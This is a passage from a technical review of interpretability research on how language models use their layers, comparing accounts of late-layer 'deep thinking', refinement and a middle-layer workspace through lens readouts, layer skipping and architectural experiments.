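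A more basic problem with treating DTR as a measure of effort is that it is a share of tokens, not a total. In the geometry example, gpt-oss-120b wrote one answer of 27,724 tokens with a DTR of 13.9% and another of 3,725 tokens with a DTR of 19.0%. The long answer ended with a placeholder, 207, after the model wrote that time was limited. The short one was correct. That works out to about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens in the wrong answer and about 710 in the right one. If each of these tokens represents a burst of hard thinking, the wrong answer involved more than five times as many bursts. DTR is higher for the right answer only because deep-thinking tokens make up a larger share of it, and a larger share could mean efficient reasoning as easily as effortful reasoning.

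### Changing the distance measure

DTR depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. Chen and colleagues tried two alternatives with gpt-oss-120b at the medium level, keeping the other settings the same:

| Distance | Correlation on AIME 2025 | Correlation on HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance between vectors | 0.633 | 0.172 |
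| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

If settling were measured with KL divergence instead of Jensen–Shannon, the same model's same answers on AIME 2025 would support the conclusion that late settling is a bad sign. Chen and colleagues reply that KL is asymmetric and numerically unstable, especially when early layers spread probability over many tokens, and that the results justify choosing Jensen–Shannon.

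A simpler explanation may be that a threshold of 0.5 is stricter for KL divergence than for Jensen–Shannon divergence. When the final prediction is nearly certain of one token, the lens must give that token a probability of about 29% to reach a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.5, but about 61% to reach a KL divergence of 0.5 (using natural logarithms). The KL figure is close to the 58% required by a Jensen–Shannon threshold of 0.25, and Chen and colleagues report a flatter trend at 0.25 in a separate test on gpt-oss-20b. The reversal may therefore come more from the strictness of the threshold than from the choice of formula. The position of the deep zone matters less. In the same test, which used one model and one benchmark, the trend stayed positive when the start of the zone was moved between 80% and 95% of the way through the layers.

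This partly defends DTR, since a fair comparison would adjust the threshold for each distance. But the idea of thinking harder doesn't determine whether a prediction counts as settled at 29% or at 61%. Chen and colleagues chose the setting that best tracked accuracy, so its correlation with accuracy isn't independent evidence that it captures effort.

### Guess first, refine later

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found independent support for the general picture in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026, first published October 2025). They describe a guess-and-refine process in which early layers predict common words and later layers replace them with words that suit the context. They studied GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B using the tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens that adds a small trained correction at each layer so that the output step can decode that layer better.

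At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked prediction was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases. Those ten tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions, and later layers replaced almost 80% of the early predictions that were one of the ten. Gupta and colleagues explain this as a sensible default, since a very common word is the best guess before the attention layers have gathered much context.

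They also found that some kinds of token reach the right prediction later than others:

- Function words, such as "the" and "of", and punctuation appeared earlier on average than nouns, verbs and adjectives.

- When a recalled fact took several tokens, as in "New York City", the first token appeared much later than the others.

- In multiple-choice questions, the models usually brought the valid options to the top in the first half of the stack. Their preference among the options kept changing after that.

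All of this agrees with Chen and colleagues' opening example. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more depth for more complex tasks, and they describe the second stage of answering a multiple-choice question as reasoning between the options.

They supported the two stages with activation patching. While Pythia-6.9B was answering a question with the options A, B, C and D, they replaced its vector at one layer with a vector from a task whose answers were "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter if the replacement was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if it was at a late one. The switch came at about the layer where the valid options reached the top of the tuned lens's ranking, so the lens was tracking something that affects the output.

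The experiment shows that the vector carries the set of possible answers by that point, but not that the later layers reason about which one is right. In the sentiment task, the lens on average favoured "positive" all the way to the last layer, which looks more like a default answer than the result of deliberation.

Predictability could explain much of the rest. After "New York", "City" is easy to guess. Function words are easy too, because grammar often leaves few choices. Other tokens, such as the name a model picks for a character in a story, can be hard to predict without needing any reasoning. Such a name might settle late only because several names were about equally good.

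### Which tokens fill the late zone

Yauw and colleagues applied DTR to three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, using problems in mathematics, code, logic and common sense. They kept the settings of 0.5 and 0.85 but used their stricter rule for settling. Between 46% and 76% of tokens counted as deep. The most typical deep tokens were spaces, punctuation such as the comma and full stop, and function words such as "the".

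This seems to contradict both Chen and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, who found such tokens settling early. Part of the conflict may arise because commas and function words are so common. They could top a list of late-settling tokens even if each one settled late less often than a number or a noun does. The methods also differ. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the right token reached a given rank, whereas Yauw and colleagues required the whole distribution to stay close to the final one. A distribution can't stay close before it first gets close, so the stricter rule makes tokens more likely to count as late-settling.

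DTR classes about half or more of all tokens as deep, which Yauw and colleagues conclude is too many for it to be informative by itself. They do find some support for a link with reasoning. They used a separate statistic to identify the tokens whose final-layer vectors were most closely related to the correct answer, often words such as "So", "Wait" and "First". These made up only 1% to 3% of all tokens, and on average 82% of them were also deep by DTR's standard, moderately higher than the 46% to 76% for tokens in general.

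Since DTR pools every kind of token, it can also change when the mix of tokens changes. Suppose that 40% of numbers settle late but only 10% of other tokens do. An answer in which half the tokens are numbers would have a DTR of 25%, while a wordier answer in which one token in five is a number would have a DTR of 16%, even though the model could process each number the same way in both. Terse, calculation-heavy answers may also be more likely to be right, which would make DTR correlate with accuracy even without harder thinking.

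Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, found this kind of error in another measure of depth. They compared how much disturbing early and late layers hurt models on mathematics solutions and on encyclopedia text. At first, early layers seemed to matter more for mathematics. In the three models they examined in full, the effect came from whitespace-only tokens, which were about three times as common in the mathematics. Excluding those tokens reversed the effect. These results don't show that DTR has the same problem, but comparing DTR within each type of token would be an easy way to check.

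### Late settling is often the normal case

How often tokens settle late varies widely between models. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) ran six open-weight models on nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films. Hu defined the settling layer as the first layer where the lens's top token matched the final one and stayed the same in all later layers. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20b, and was above half in five of the six models.

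In gpt-oss-20b, the median token settled at a relative depth of 0.87, roughly where Chen and colleagues' deep zone begins, even though none of the prompts was a competition problem. If most tokens in gpt-oss-20b settle late even when it writes about films, late settling alone can't show when that model is working on something hard. DTR might still separate one answer from another through small differences around a high baseline, but the same DTR could be high for Llama and low for gpt-oss.

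*Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that answers questions about sound. It used the logit lens on 34,998 generated tokens and found that decisions were concentrated in the upper layers, with a peak at layer 47, the last one. The marker that opens the model's reasoning converged at layer 45 and the final answer at layer 47, which the paper interprets as two extra layers of computation devoted to the answer. But the marker that closes the reasoning also converged at layer 47, and a formatting marker is unlikely to involve the same kind of computation.

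One difference between models does favour Chen and colleagues. The only base model in Hu's sample, which had no further training as an assistant or a reasoner, settled earliest. Meng and colleagues also found that collapse came later in models trained with reinforcement learning than in their base versions, and they describe the longer period of uncertainty as deliberation.

Both comparisons have flaws. Hu's base model often repeated itself, and one run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 distinct ones, so much of its text was easy to predict. Meng and colleagues drew their full set of curves from problems that the trained model solved and the base model didn't. Further training could also change how intermediate layers represent information, so that the logit lens would show later settling even if the model reached its answer at the same layer as before.

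## The case that the second half of the network refines an answer already formed

A prediction that keeps changing into the late layers might mean that the model is still working something out, or that it is adjusting the odds among words it has already shortlisted. Csordás and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by disturbing the layers as well as reading them. Most of their experiments run Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They chose math because earlier studies had found it unusually sensitive to disturbed layers, which makes it a good place to look for layers that build on one another.

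They ask whether deep models use their extra layers for composition, in which a layer computes something new from a result of earlier layers. They conclude that this happens mainly in the first half of the network, and they think the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the current token.

### Smaller updates that reinforce what is there

The simplest measurement compares the length of each layer's update with the length of the residual stream it joins:

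relative size(l) = ‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio is fairly steady through the first half, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers. The drop is steepest in the attention parts. It also appears in the 8B and 405B versions.

A small update can still matter a great deal. If two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a slight push in the right direction changes which one the model writes. So Csordás and colleagues also looked at direction, using the cosine similarity between the update and the stream:

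cos(l) = (a(l) + m(l)) · h(l) / (‖a(l) + m(l)‖ ‖h(l)‖)

They interpret a value near zero as writing something new, a negative value as erasing something, and a positive value as strengthening what is already there. The value is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a stretch after that, and largely negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive near the middle of the network, at about the same place where the updates shrink.

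The flip to a positive cosine doesn't rule out new content. An update with a cosine of 0.3 still has a component at right angles to the stream that is 95% as long as the whole update. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that if a layer writes a new feature while strengthening old ones, the new one won't show up in this measure.

### Skipping one layer

Layer skipping is a more direct test. For each later layer l, write u(l) for its update in the normal run and ū(l) for its update when the model skips layer s:

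change(s, l) = ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

A value of 0 means that layer l's update did not change, and a value of 1 means that it changed by as much as its own length. Csordás and colleagues also recorded how much the output probabilities changed.

They then repeated the test for future tokens only, skipping the layer for every token up to a chosen position and measuring the effect on the tokens after it. Suppose a problem says Anna buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and then uses 10. The model might work out 36 while reading about the boxes and need that number again when it subtracts. If a layer produced the 36, skipping that layer at the earlier tokens should disturb the later ones.

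| Effect of skipping one layer | Layer in the first half | Layer in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers' updates, all tokens | Strong | Weak |
| Output probabilities, all tokens | Strong | About as strong |
| Later layers' updates, future tokens only | Strong | Almost none, except for a few layers at the very top |
| Output probabilities, future tokens only | Clear | Minimal |

Late layers therefore matter for the word the model is about to produce, but later layers and later tokens depend little on what they add. This is the main reason Csordás and colleagues describe these layers as refining an answer. In a chain of dependent steps, removing one step should change the steps after it. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, removing a layer changes the output but leaves what the other late layers compute mostly unchanged, which looks more like separate corrections than a chain. The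 researchers also found no sign that the model shifts work to later layers on harder questions.

The logit lens fits this account, since its predictions start converging on the final ones at about the layer where the other measures change. But this convergence doesn't show which view is right, because Chen and colleagues interpret changing predictions in the late layers as deep thinking, while Csordás and colleagues interpret much the same pattern as refinement. The case for refinement therefore depends on the layer-skipping results.

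### How much the skipping results prove

The effect on later layers is weak partly because the updates are small, so the two measurements are not fully independent evidence. If an update is 3% as long as the stream and at right angles to it, removing it turns the stream by less than two degrees, and the next layer receives almost the same input as before.

Some fading towards the top is also inevitable in the future-token result. Information never moves back down the stack within a pass, so the top layer's update can't reach later tokens at all, and layer 79 of 80 can affect them only through layer 80. This constraint doesn't make a sharp fall near the middle inevitable, because about 40 layers remain above that point.

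More importantly, the experiment keeps the text fixed, so it doesn't measure how late layers affect later tokens by changing what the model writes. If the late layers lead the model to write "35" instead of "36", everything it writes afterwards may go wrong. A model that reasons in writing passes most of its results along this way. The finding is that late layers leave little *in the residual stream* for later tokens to use, but they could still determine the course of the whole answer through the words they select.

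"Refinement" is also a broad word that covers both raising the leading answer's probability from 90% to 95% and choosing between answers A and C. In the multiple-choice tests by Gupta and colleagues, models usually made that choice in the second half of the network. If that choice is refinement, then refinement can decide whether the answer is right, and the claim that the answer has already formed by the middle is too strong.

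Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect over all tokens and prompts instead of the average, because some late layers might matter only on the rare occasions when a deep computation needs them. This makes their negative result stronger, since a low maximum means that no tested token showed a large effect. It also makes the positive results weaker evidence, because a first-half layer looks important even if it mattered for only one token. Similarly, "about as strong" in the table means that each late layer had a large effect on at least one token, which may not be typical. Ten word problems are also too few to show that late composition is rare in general.

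The pattern held in most of the other models they tested, including the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the published version of the paper adds the OLMo 2 family. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers seemed to work independently and accumulate information in the residual stream. The model combined information across tokens only from around layer 40 of 64, mostly in a single layer. Its late layers still had a reduced effect on future predictions, but the idea that the first half composes an answer and the second half refines it describes this model poorly.

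Other groups have found similar patterns with similar tools. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied the method to Qwen 2.5 models and confirmed that they underuse their depth, though it also calls for better-validated measures. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) studied 26 variants of protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Often, some layers did most of the useful computation while the others made small refinements. Some of those models fill in masked positions instead of predicting the next one, so the pattern isn't limited to next-token prediction.

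### Is a deeper model a stretched shallow one?

If a bigger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, a smaller model's internal states should be a poor guide to what happens in them. Csordás and colleagues tested this on two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map W to predict the large model's vector from the small model's vector on the same text. They scored each map by its relative error:

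error(m, l) = ‖h_large(l) − W · h_small(m)‖ / ‖h_large(l)‖

That meant 1,344 separate maps. The best ones lay along a diagonal, meaning they connected layers at the same relative depth. Layer 14 of the small model, for example, would correspond to roughly layer 24 of the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is probably a "stretched out" version of the small one that does the same thing in more, smaller steps.

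The diagonal is good evidence that the two models hold similar information at similar relative depths, but much weaker evidence that they compute it in the same way. For example, if one program looks up 6 × 7 in a table and another adds 7 six times, both end up storing 42, and a linear map between their stored results would fit perfectly.

The maps also predict the whole residual stream, which carries forward almost everything from the layers below. Csordás and colleagues report that neighbouring layers often have a cosine similarity close to 1. If a layer of the large model adds an update 5% as long as the stream, a map with a relative error of 0.2 could miss that update completely and still look accurate. Predicting each layer's update instead of the whole stream would be a harder test of whether the large model does anything new. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, both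 from the same family, and the researchers say it needs repeating on different and deeper ones.

Any account of later layers as idle or merely polishing also has to explain why deeper models do better. Csordás and colleagues ran a regression on 132 base models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Depth strongly predicted performance (p < 0.0001) even after they controlled for the widths of the residual stream and the feed-forward layers, and the result held when they grouped the models by family. This is a correlation, and the regression did not include the amount of training data, but it makes the extra layers hard to dismiss as useless. Csordás and colleagues suggest that smaller steps bring real but diminishing gains. The extra layers might also be doing something that the researchers' measures don't detect.

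### The curse of depth

Why would training produce late layers like these? One explanation starts with the way the residual stream grows. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple version. Suppose every layer adds an independent vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up, so on average

‖h(L)‖² = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = L

and the stream has a length of about √L. After 64 layers, the stream is about 8 units long and one more update of length 1 is an eighth of that. To overwrite what is there, a layer would need an output about as long as the stream itself. Training can give late layers larger weights to compensate, but most training recipes include weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights.

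Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trace the problem to the position of the normalisation step. Nearly all current models use Pre-LN, which normalises a copy of the stream before each part of a layer reads it. If f is that part, its output is

y = x + f(Norm(x))

and the effect of a small change in x is

dy/dx = I + f′(Norm(x)) · Norm′(x)

The identity matrix, I, passes a small change in the input on unaltered. The second term is the layer's own response to that change. Normalising divides x by its size, so this term shrinks as the stream grows. In a large stream, the change therefore passes through the layer almost unaltered.

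A layer whose derivative is close to the identity can still do useful work, though people often describe such a layer as doing nothing. If a layer added the same useful vector every time, its derivative would be exactly the identity. Mathematically, a derivative close to the identity implies that the layer's update barely responds to small changes in what earlier layers wrote. Csordás and colleagues saw something close to this in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where layers affected the output but not one another.

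Under simplifying assumptions, Sun and colleagues show that the variance of the residual stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Their argument that very deep layers collapse towards the identity applies to exponential growth but not to linear growth, so the theory leaves open how strong this effect is.

Sun and colleagues' best evidence is a controlled comparison that *Mix-LN* (2024) had already reported. Two small Llama-style models with 130 million parameters differed only in where they normalised. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any single layer after the first caused little loss. In the Post-LN model, which normalises after adding each update, the early layers were dispensable and the deeper layers mattered more. So the position of the normalisation step can change which layers a model relies on, at least in a small model. Switching back to Post-LN isn't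 an easy fix, because in Sun and colleagues' tests Post-LN training failed at 250 million parameters and above.

They also point out that neighbouring late layers hold very similar vectors. This is weaker evidence, because adding each update to a running total makes neighbouring vectors similar anyway. They measure the angle between two vectors as a fraction of 180 degrees, and in DeepSeek-7B it falls below 0.2 after layer 18. If every update had the same length and pointed in a completely new direction, the angle between neighbours would be 0.25 after one update, just below 0.2 after two and about 0.07 after 18. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) makes the same point about a similarity-based measure of depth. If a model's L updates were entirely unrelated, the measure would equal 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. A 64-layer model of that kind would score 1.97, and real models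 with at least 7 billion parameters score between 1.15 and 2.30. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model's layers are redundant.

### Designs that change the pattern

If late layers contribute little because the residual stream grows with depth, slowing that growth should make them contribute more. Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l, so layer 16 receives a quarter of the usual input. In the 130-million-parameter model, this cut the variance at the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 26.73 to 25.76 in that model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in one with a billion parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. Removing a deep layer from the smallest model also did more damage than it did without the scaling,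 as expected if the deep layers were contributing more.

Results were different with longer training. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, with and without LayerNorm Scaling. They also tried two methods that grow a model during training by repeatedly inserting four new layers, which start as copies of existing ones, into the middle of the stack. MIDAS, an existing method, copies a whole block, while their own variant, LIDAS, copies the layers around the exact middle.

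One experiment tested how much the late layers added by using the tuned lens to read an answer from every layer on a small variable-assignment task. The table shows average scores for two groups of reasoning tests. "Primitives" are simple synthetic tasks, including the variable-assignment task.

| 1.7B model | Validation loss | Maths word problems | Primitives | Accuracy when read layer by layer |
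|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 | Near its final level by layer 18 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.00 | 44.38 | Peaks earlier than with standard training |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 | Rises up to the last layer |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 | Rises up to the last layer |

The grown models used their late layers more by several measures and reasoned better, with almost the same validation loss. Kapl and colleagues take this as a sign that better use of depth explains the improvement. The LayerNorm Scaling result makes that less certain, because that model scored almost ten points higher than standard training on the primitives while relying *less* on its late layers, though it did worse on the word problems. Using more of its depth may help a model reason, but a model can also improve at some reasoning tasks without doing so. The grown models' middle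 layers also develop a repeating pattern that resembles a looped model, and this repetition could account for some of the gain.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs in models of up to 512 layers. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 and got worse only at 512. The paper's own method had the lowest loss at every depth. The Pre-LN result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the curse of depth, in which added layers soon contribute almost nothing, but it is compatible with a weaker version, in which each added layer helps less than the one before. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) supports the weaker version with controlled experiments in which deeper models used their layers less effectively.

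A more radical change is to stop simply adding the updates up. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI replaces the running total with a weighted average that each layer takes for itself:

input to layer l = α(0)·v(0) + α(1)·v(1) + … + α(l−1)·v(l−1)

Here v(0) is the embedding and the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights α add up to one and depend on the token and the receiving layer. A late layer can therefore weight one early output heavily instead of receiving everything in a single sum, and the input doesn't keep growing with depth. To save memory, the version for large models adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and takes the weighted average over the blocks.

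The Kimi Team tested the block version in a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size of the layers' outputs stayed bounded across the stack, and the training signal reached the layers more evenly. In separate scaling experiments, the design matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. *Attention Residuals* reports that the large model's scores rose from 36.9 to 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond and from 53.5 to 57.1 on a mathematics benchmark, but only from 73.5 to 74.6 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Other developers have started to use the design, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with blocks of four transformer layers. These results suggest that plain addition was limiting models' performance. But bounded output sizes don't show that late layers now build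 on one another. Repeating the skipping tests on such a model would be a more direct check.

How much a model uses its later layers may depend on its training objective as well as its architecture. Csordás and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic and replaced each token's vector with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to see how late in the network the model still needed it. An ordinary transformer trained to predict both questions and answers made little use of its second half. When they trained it to predict only the answers, it used many more of its layers. They argue that the wording of a question is hard to predict, so a model that has to predict it spends capacity spreading probability over the many ways it could continue. MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers, used more of its depth than the ordinary transformer even when it had to predict the questions.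 These comparisons rest on four examples that the researchers inspected by hand, but they suggest that models learn from training to devote their second half to refinement, and that different training could put those layers to other uses.

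## The case that reasoning is concentrated in the middle layers

In a third account, early layers assemble the input, middle layers do most of the flexible computation, and the last few layers turn the result into a token. Csordás and colleagues also think the last layers mainly help predict the next token. However, the middle layers in this account can extend far into the second half of the network, where they found that layers mostly refine the prediction.

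### Four stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of this account after skipping single layers and swapping neighbouring ones, so that layer 11, for example, ran before layer 10. They did this at every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a large public collection of text.

The models still chose their original top token 72% to 95% of the time. The first and last layers were much more fragile than the middle ones. Skipping or moving the first layer wrecked every model's predictions, and swapping the last two layers did the same in some models. In the middle, swapping layers did less harm than skipping them.

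Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, some of them on newer models, to propose four stages:

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Joining word pieces and names into units | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Building up meaning from context | Word senses become easiest to read, but the logit lens is still very uncertain |
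| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turning meaning into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and peak at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Roughly the last tenth | Removing unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens take over |

None of this tests reasoning directly. The researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the model's internal vectors whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Even at the best layers, the probe was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stages also fit the refinement account quite well, because the model starts turning meaning into predictions about halfway through its layers.

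The swapping result is slight evidence against the idea that reasoning happens in the middle layers. If two layers can change places with little effect, the upper one can't depend much on the lower one. But most words in ordinary text don't need a chain of reasoning, so a test averaged over all of them could easily miss the few that do. Lad and colleagues say that their stages overlap and describe averages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

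### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) has much more direct evidence. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, even if it isn't about to say them.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes a token's vector at layer l. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector for that token and for every later one. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that records how much each number in a final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier vector. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over many token positions and a thousand prompts:

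J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for all positions t and t′ ≥ t

Here h(l, t) is the vector at layer l for the token at position t. The lens multiplies an intermediate vector by this average matrix before applying the usual output step:

lens(l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J(l) · h(l)))

Replacing J(l) with the identity matrix turns the formula into the logit lens, which therefore assumes that a concept keeps the same direction in every layer. For example, if a vector had only two numbers, layer 20 might store "spider" in the first while the output step reads it from the second. The logit lens would miss it. If later layers usually carry the first number over into the second, J(20) includes that step and the Jacobian lens detects "spider".

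The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later tokens, whereas the logit lens covers only the next one. This difference mattered a lot in the paper's tests, where versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single token did only slightly better than the logit lens.

The tuned lens, which Gupta and colleagues used, also applies a correction at each layer, but that correction is trained to match the model's final output. This makes the lens a poor tool for finding out how the model reached that output. Gurnee and colleagues found that when a question has a hidden intermediate step, the lens tends to skip ahead to the answer.

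The Jacobian lens also has limitations. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is a list of words with no indication of how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without showing that the model has connected them.

### A band from 38% to 92% of the depth

Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers. In roughly the first 38% of the model's depth, the lens showed little that made sense. Between about 38% and 92%, it showed abstract concepts that often persisted from one token to the next. After that, it mostly showed the word the model was about to write.

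They call the middle band a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The band's edges are approximate, since the sampled layers are about four percentage points of depth apart, and the transitions are more gradual in some models.

The lower edge could be an artifact of the lens, because an average linear approximation may work badly when most of the network still lies ahead. The researchers looked for a change at the same depth without using the lens. They blended the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and gradually shifted the blend from one country to the other. The internal vector moved smoothly between the two countries in early layers, but flipped sharply between them from about layer 38.

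That is good evidence that something changes at this depth, but settling on one of two countries isn't reasoning. Useful computation could also happen in earlier layers in a form the lens can't decode. Liu and colleagues' very early readouts of four-hop answers may be an example.

### Swapping a hidden step

The best evidence that the middle layers take part in reasoning comes from changing their contents. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8" without writing "spider". Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the model's internal vectors pointed in the lens's "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two values and left the rest of each vector unchanged. The model then answered "6".

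On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures may be partly due to the lens's restriction to single tokens, because swaps in related experiments failed mostly when the original concept was already weak in the lens.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the hidden step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction already contains some "eight", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If that were true, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

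Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the research, and its shorter summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), links to their commentaries. One reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. On some prompts, though, swapping the answer in that model worked about as well as swapping the hidden step, so the two are not always easy to separate. The reviewer still found the swaps persuasive, but considered the lens more useful for suggesting what a model is doing than for confirming it.

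Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens's directions matter more than other ways of representing the same concept. They built a vector for each hidden step without using the lens, then split it into a part readable with the lens and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part in later layers, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

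In another experiment, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Accuracy on math word problems fell less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, as one would expect if written steps can replace hidden ones.

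These results make a strong case that some reasoning depends on concepts held in the middle layers, but they don't show that activity there is a sign of reasoning. The part of that activity the lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, and the model can use information without going through that part. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was working with a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

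### Late steps and the final layers

One arithmetic example is a problem for the idea that the second half of a network only refines an answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The lens ranked 21 first at about 71% of the network's depth and 42 first at about 79%, while the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Using activation patching, they found that these intermediate values affected the computation at the same depths.

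This is a chain of dependent steps, and most of it takes place well into the second half of the stack. The finding by Csordás and colleagues therefore isn't a general rule, though it may still hold for Llama 3.1 70B, a different model that they tested on different problems. The models that Biran and colleagues studied reached the second answer by about the middle of the stack, so different tasks may also finish at very different depths.

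Late changes in the readout can also have little to do with difficulty. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers and switched to "edly", the next piece of the word, only near the final layer. Copying the rest of a word is easy, and "edly" appeared late because the middle layers were representing citrus fruits instead.

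The Jacobian and logit lenses give very similar results in the last several layers, so a logit-lens measure such as the deep-thinking ratio could also count "edly" as a late-settling token. But the logit lens might detect "edly" in an earlier layer, since it measures only the next-token prediction. Running both lenses on the same text would be an easy way to check.

The line between the workspace and the final layers is not sharp. Gurnee and colleagues placed it after looking at where their statistics changed, and they acknowledge that they have no principled definition of it. Next-token predictions also sometimes appear inside the workspace.

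### Does the band exist in other models?

The Jacobian lens doesn't work well on every model. In an independent test on GPT-2 small, the logit lens recovered the model's next token better at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens matched the logit lens at one of 23 layers and did worse at the rest. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting later tokens, which should be its strength.

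That test initially built the lens from 30 text sequences instead of a thousand, although increasing the number to 150 made little difference. GPT-2 is also a model on which the logit lens works unusually well. The failure is a reason not to assume that every transformer has a workspace this lens can find, but it doesn't refute the results on Claude. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and don't know how the workspace changes with size.

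Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, looked for a similar band in gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The models had to move through a grid towards a goal, reasoning in writing before each step. At each layer, the researchers added up the probabilities that the Jacobian lens gave to a chosen set of words related to direction. In both models, this total was high across a broad middle band and fell sharply in the final layers. In gpt-oss-20b, it peaked at layer 15 of 24.

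They also trained probes to predict which way the model would move if it had to answer at that point. In gpt-oss-20b, these probes did about equally well from layer 11 to layer 20. A linear probe did best at layer 17, where it scored 82%, and it scored 80% at layer 15. Guessing would score 25%.

However, the lens alone did little better than guessing. The direction word it ranked highest at layer 15 was correct 27% of the time. The lens could therefore detect that the model was handling information about direction, but not which direction it would choose. The drop in the lens's signal near the top is weak evidence that reasoning has stopped, because the final layers mostly represent the next written word, which is usually not a direction. Dimofte and colleagues do not claim that the model uses the information their probes found.

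### Running the middle layers twice

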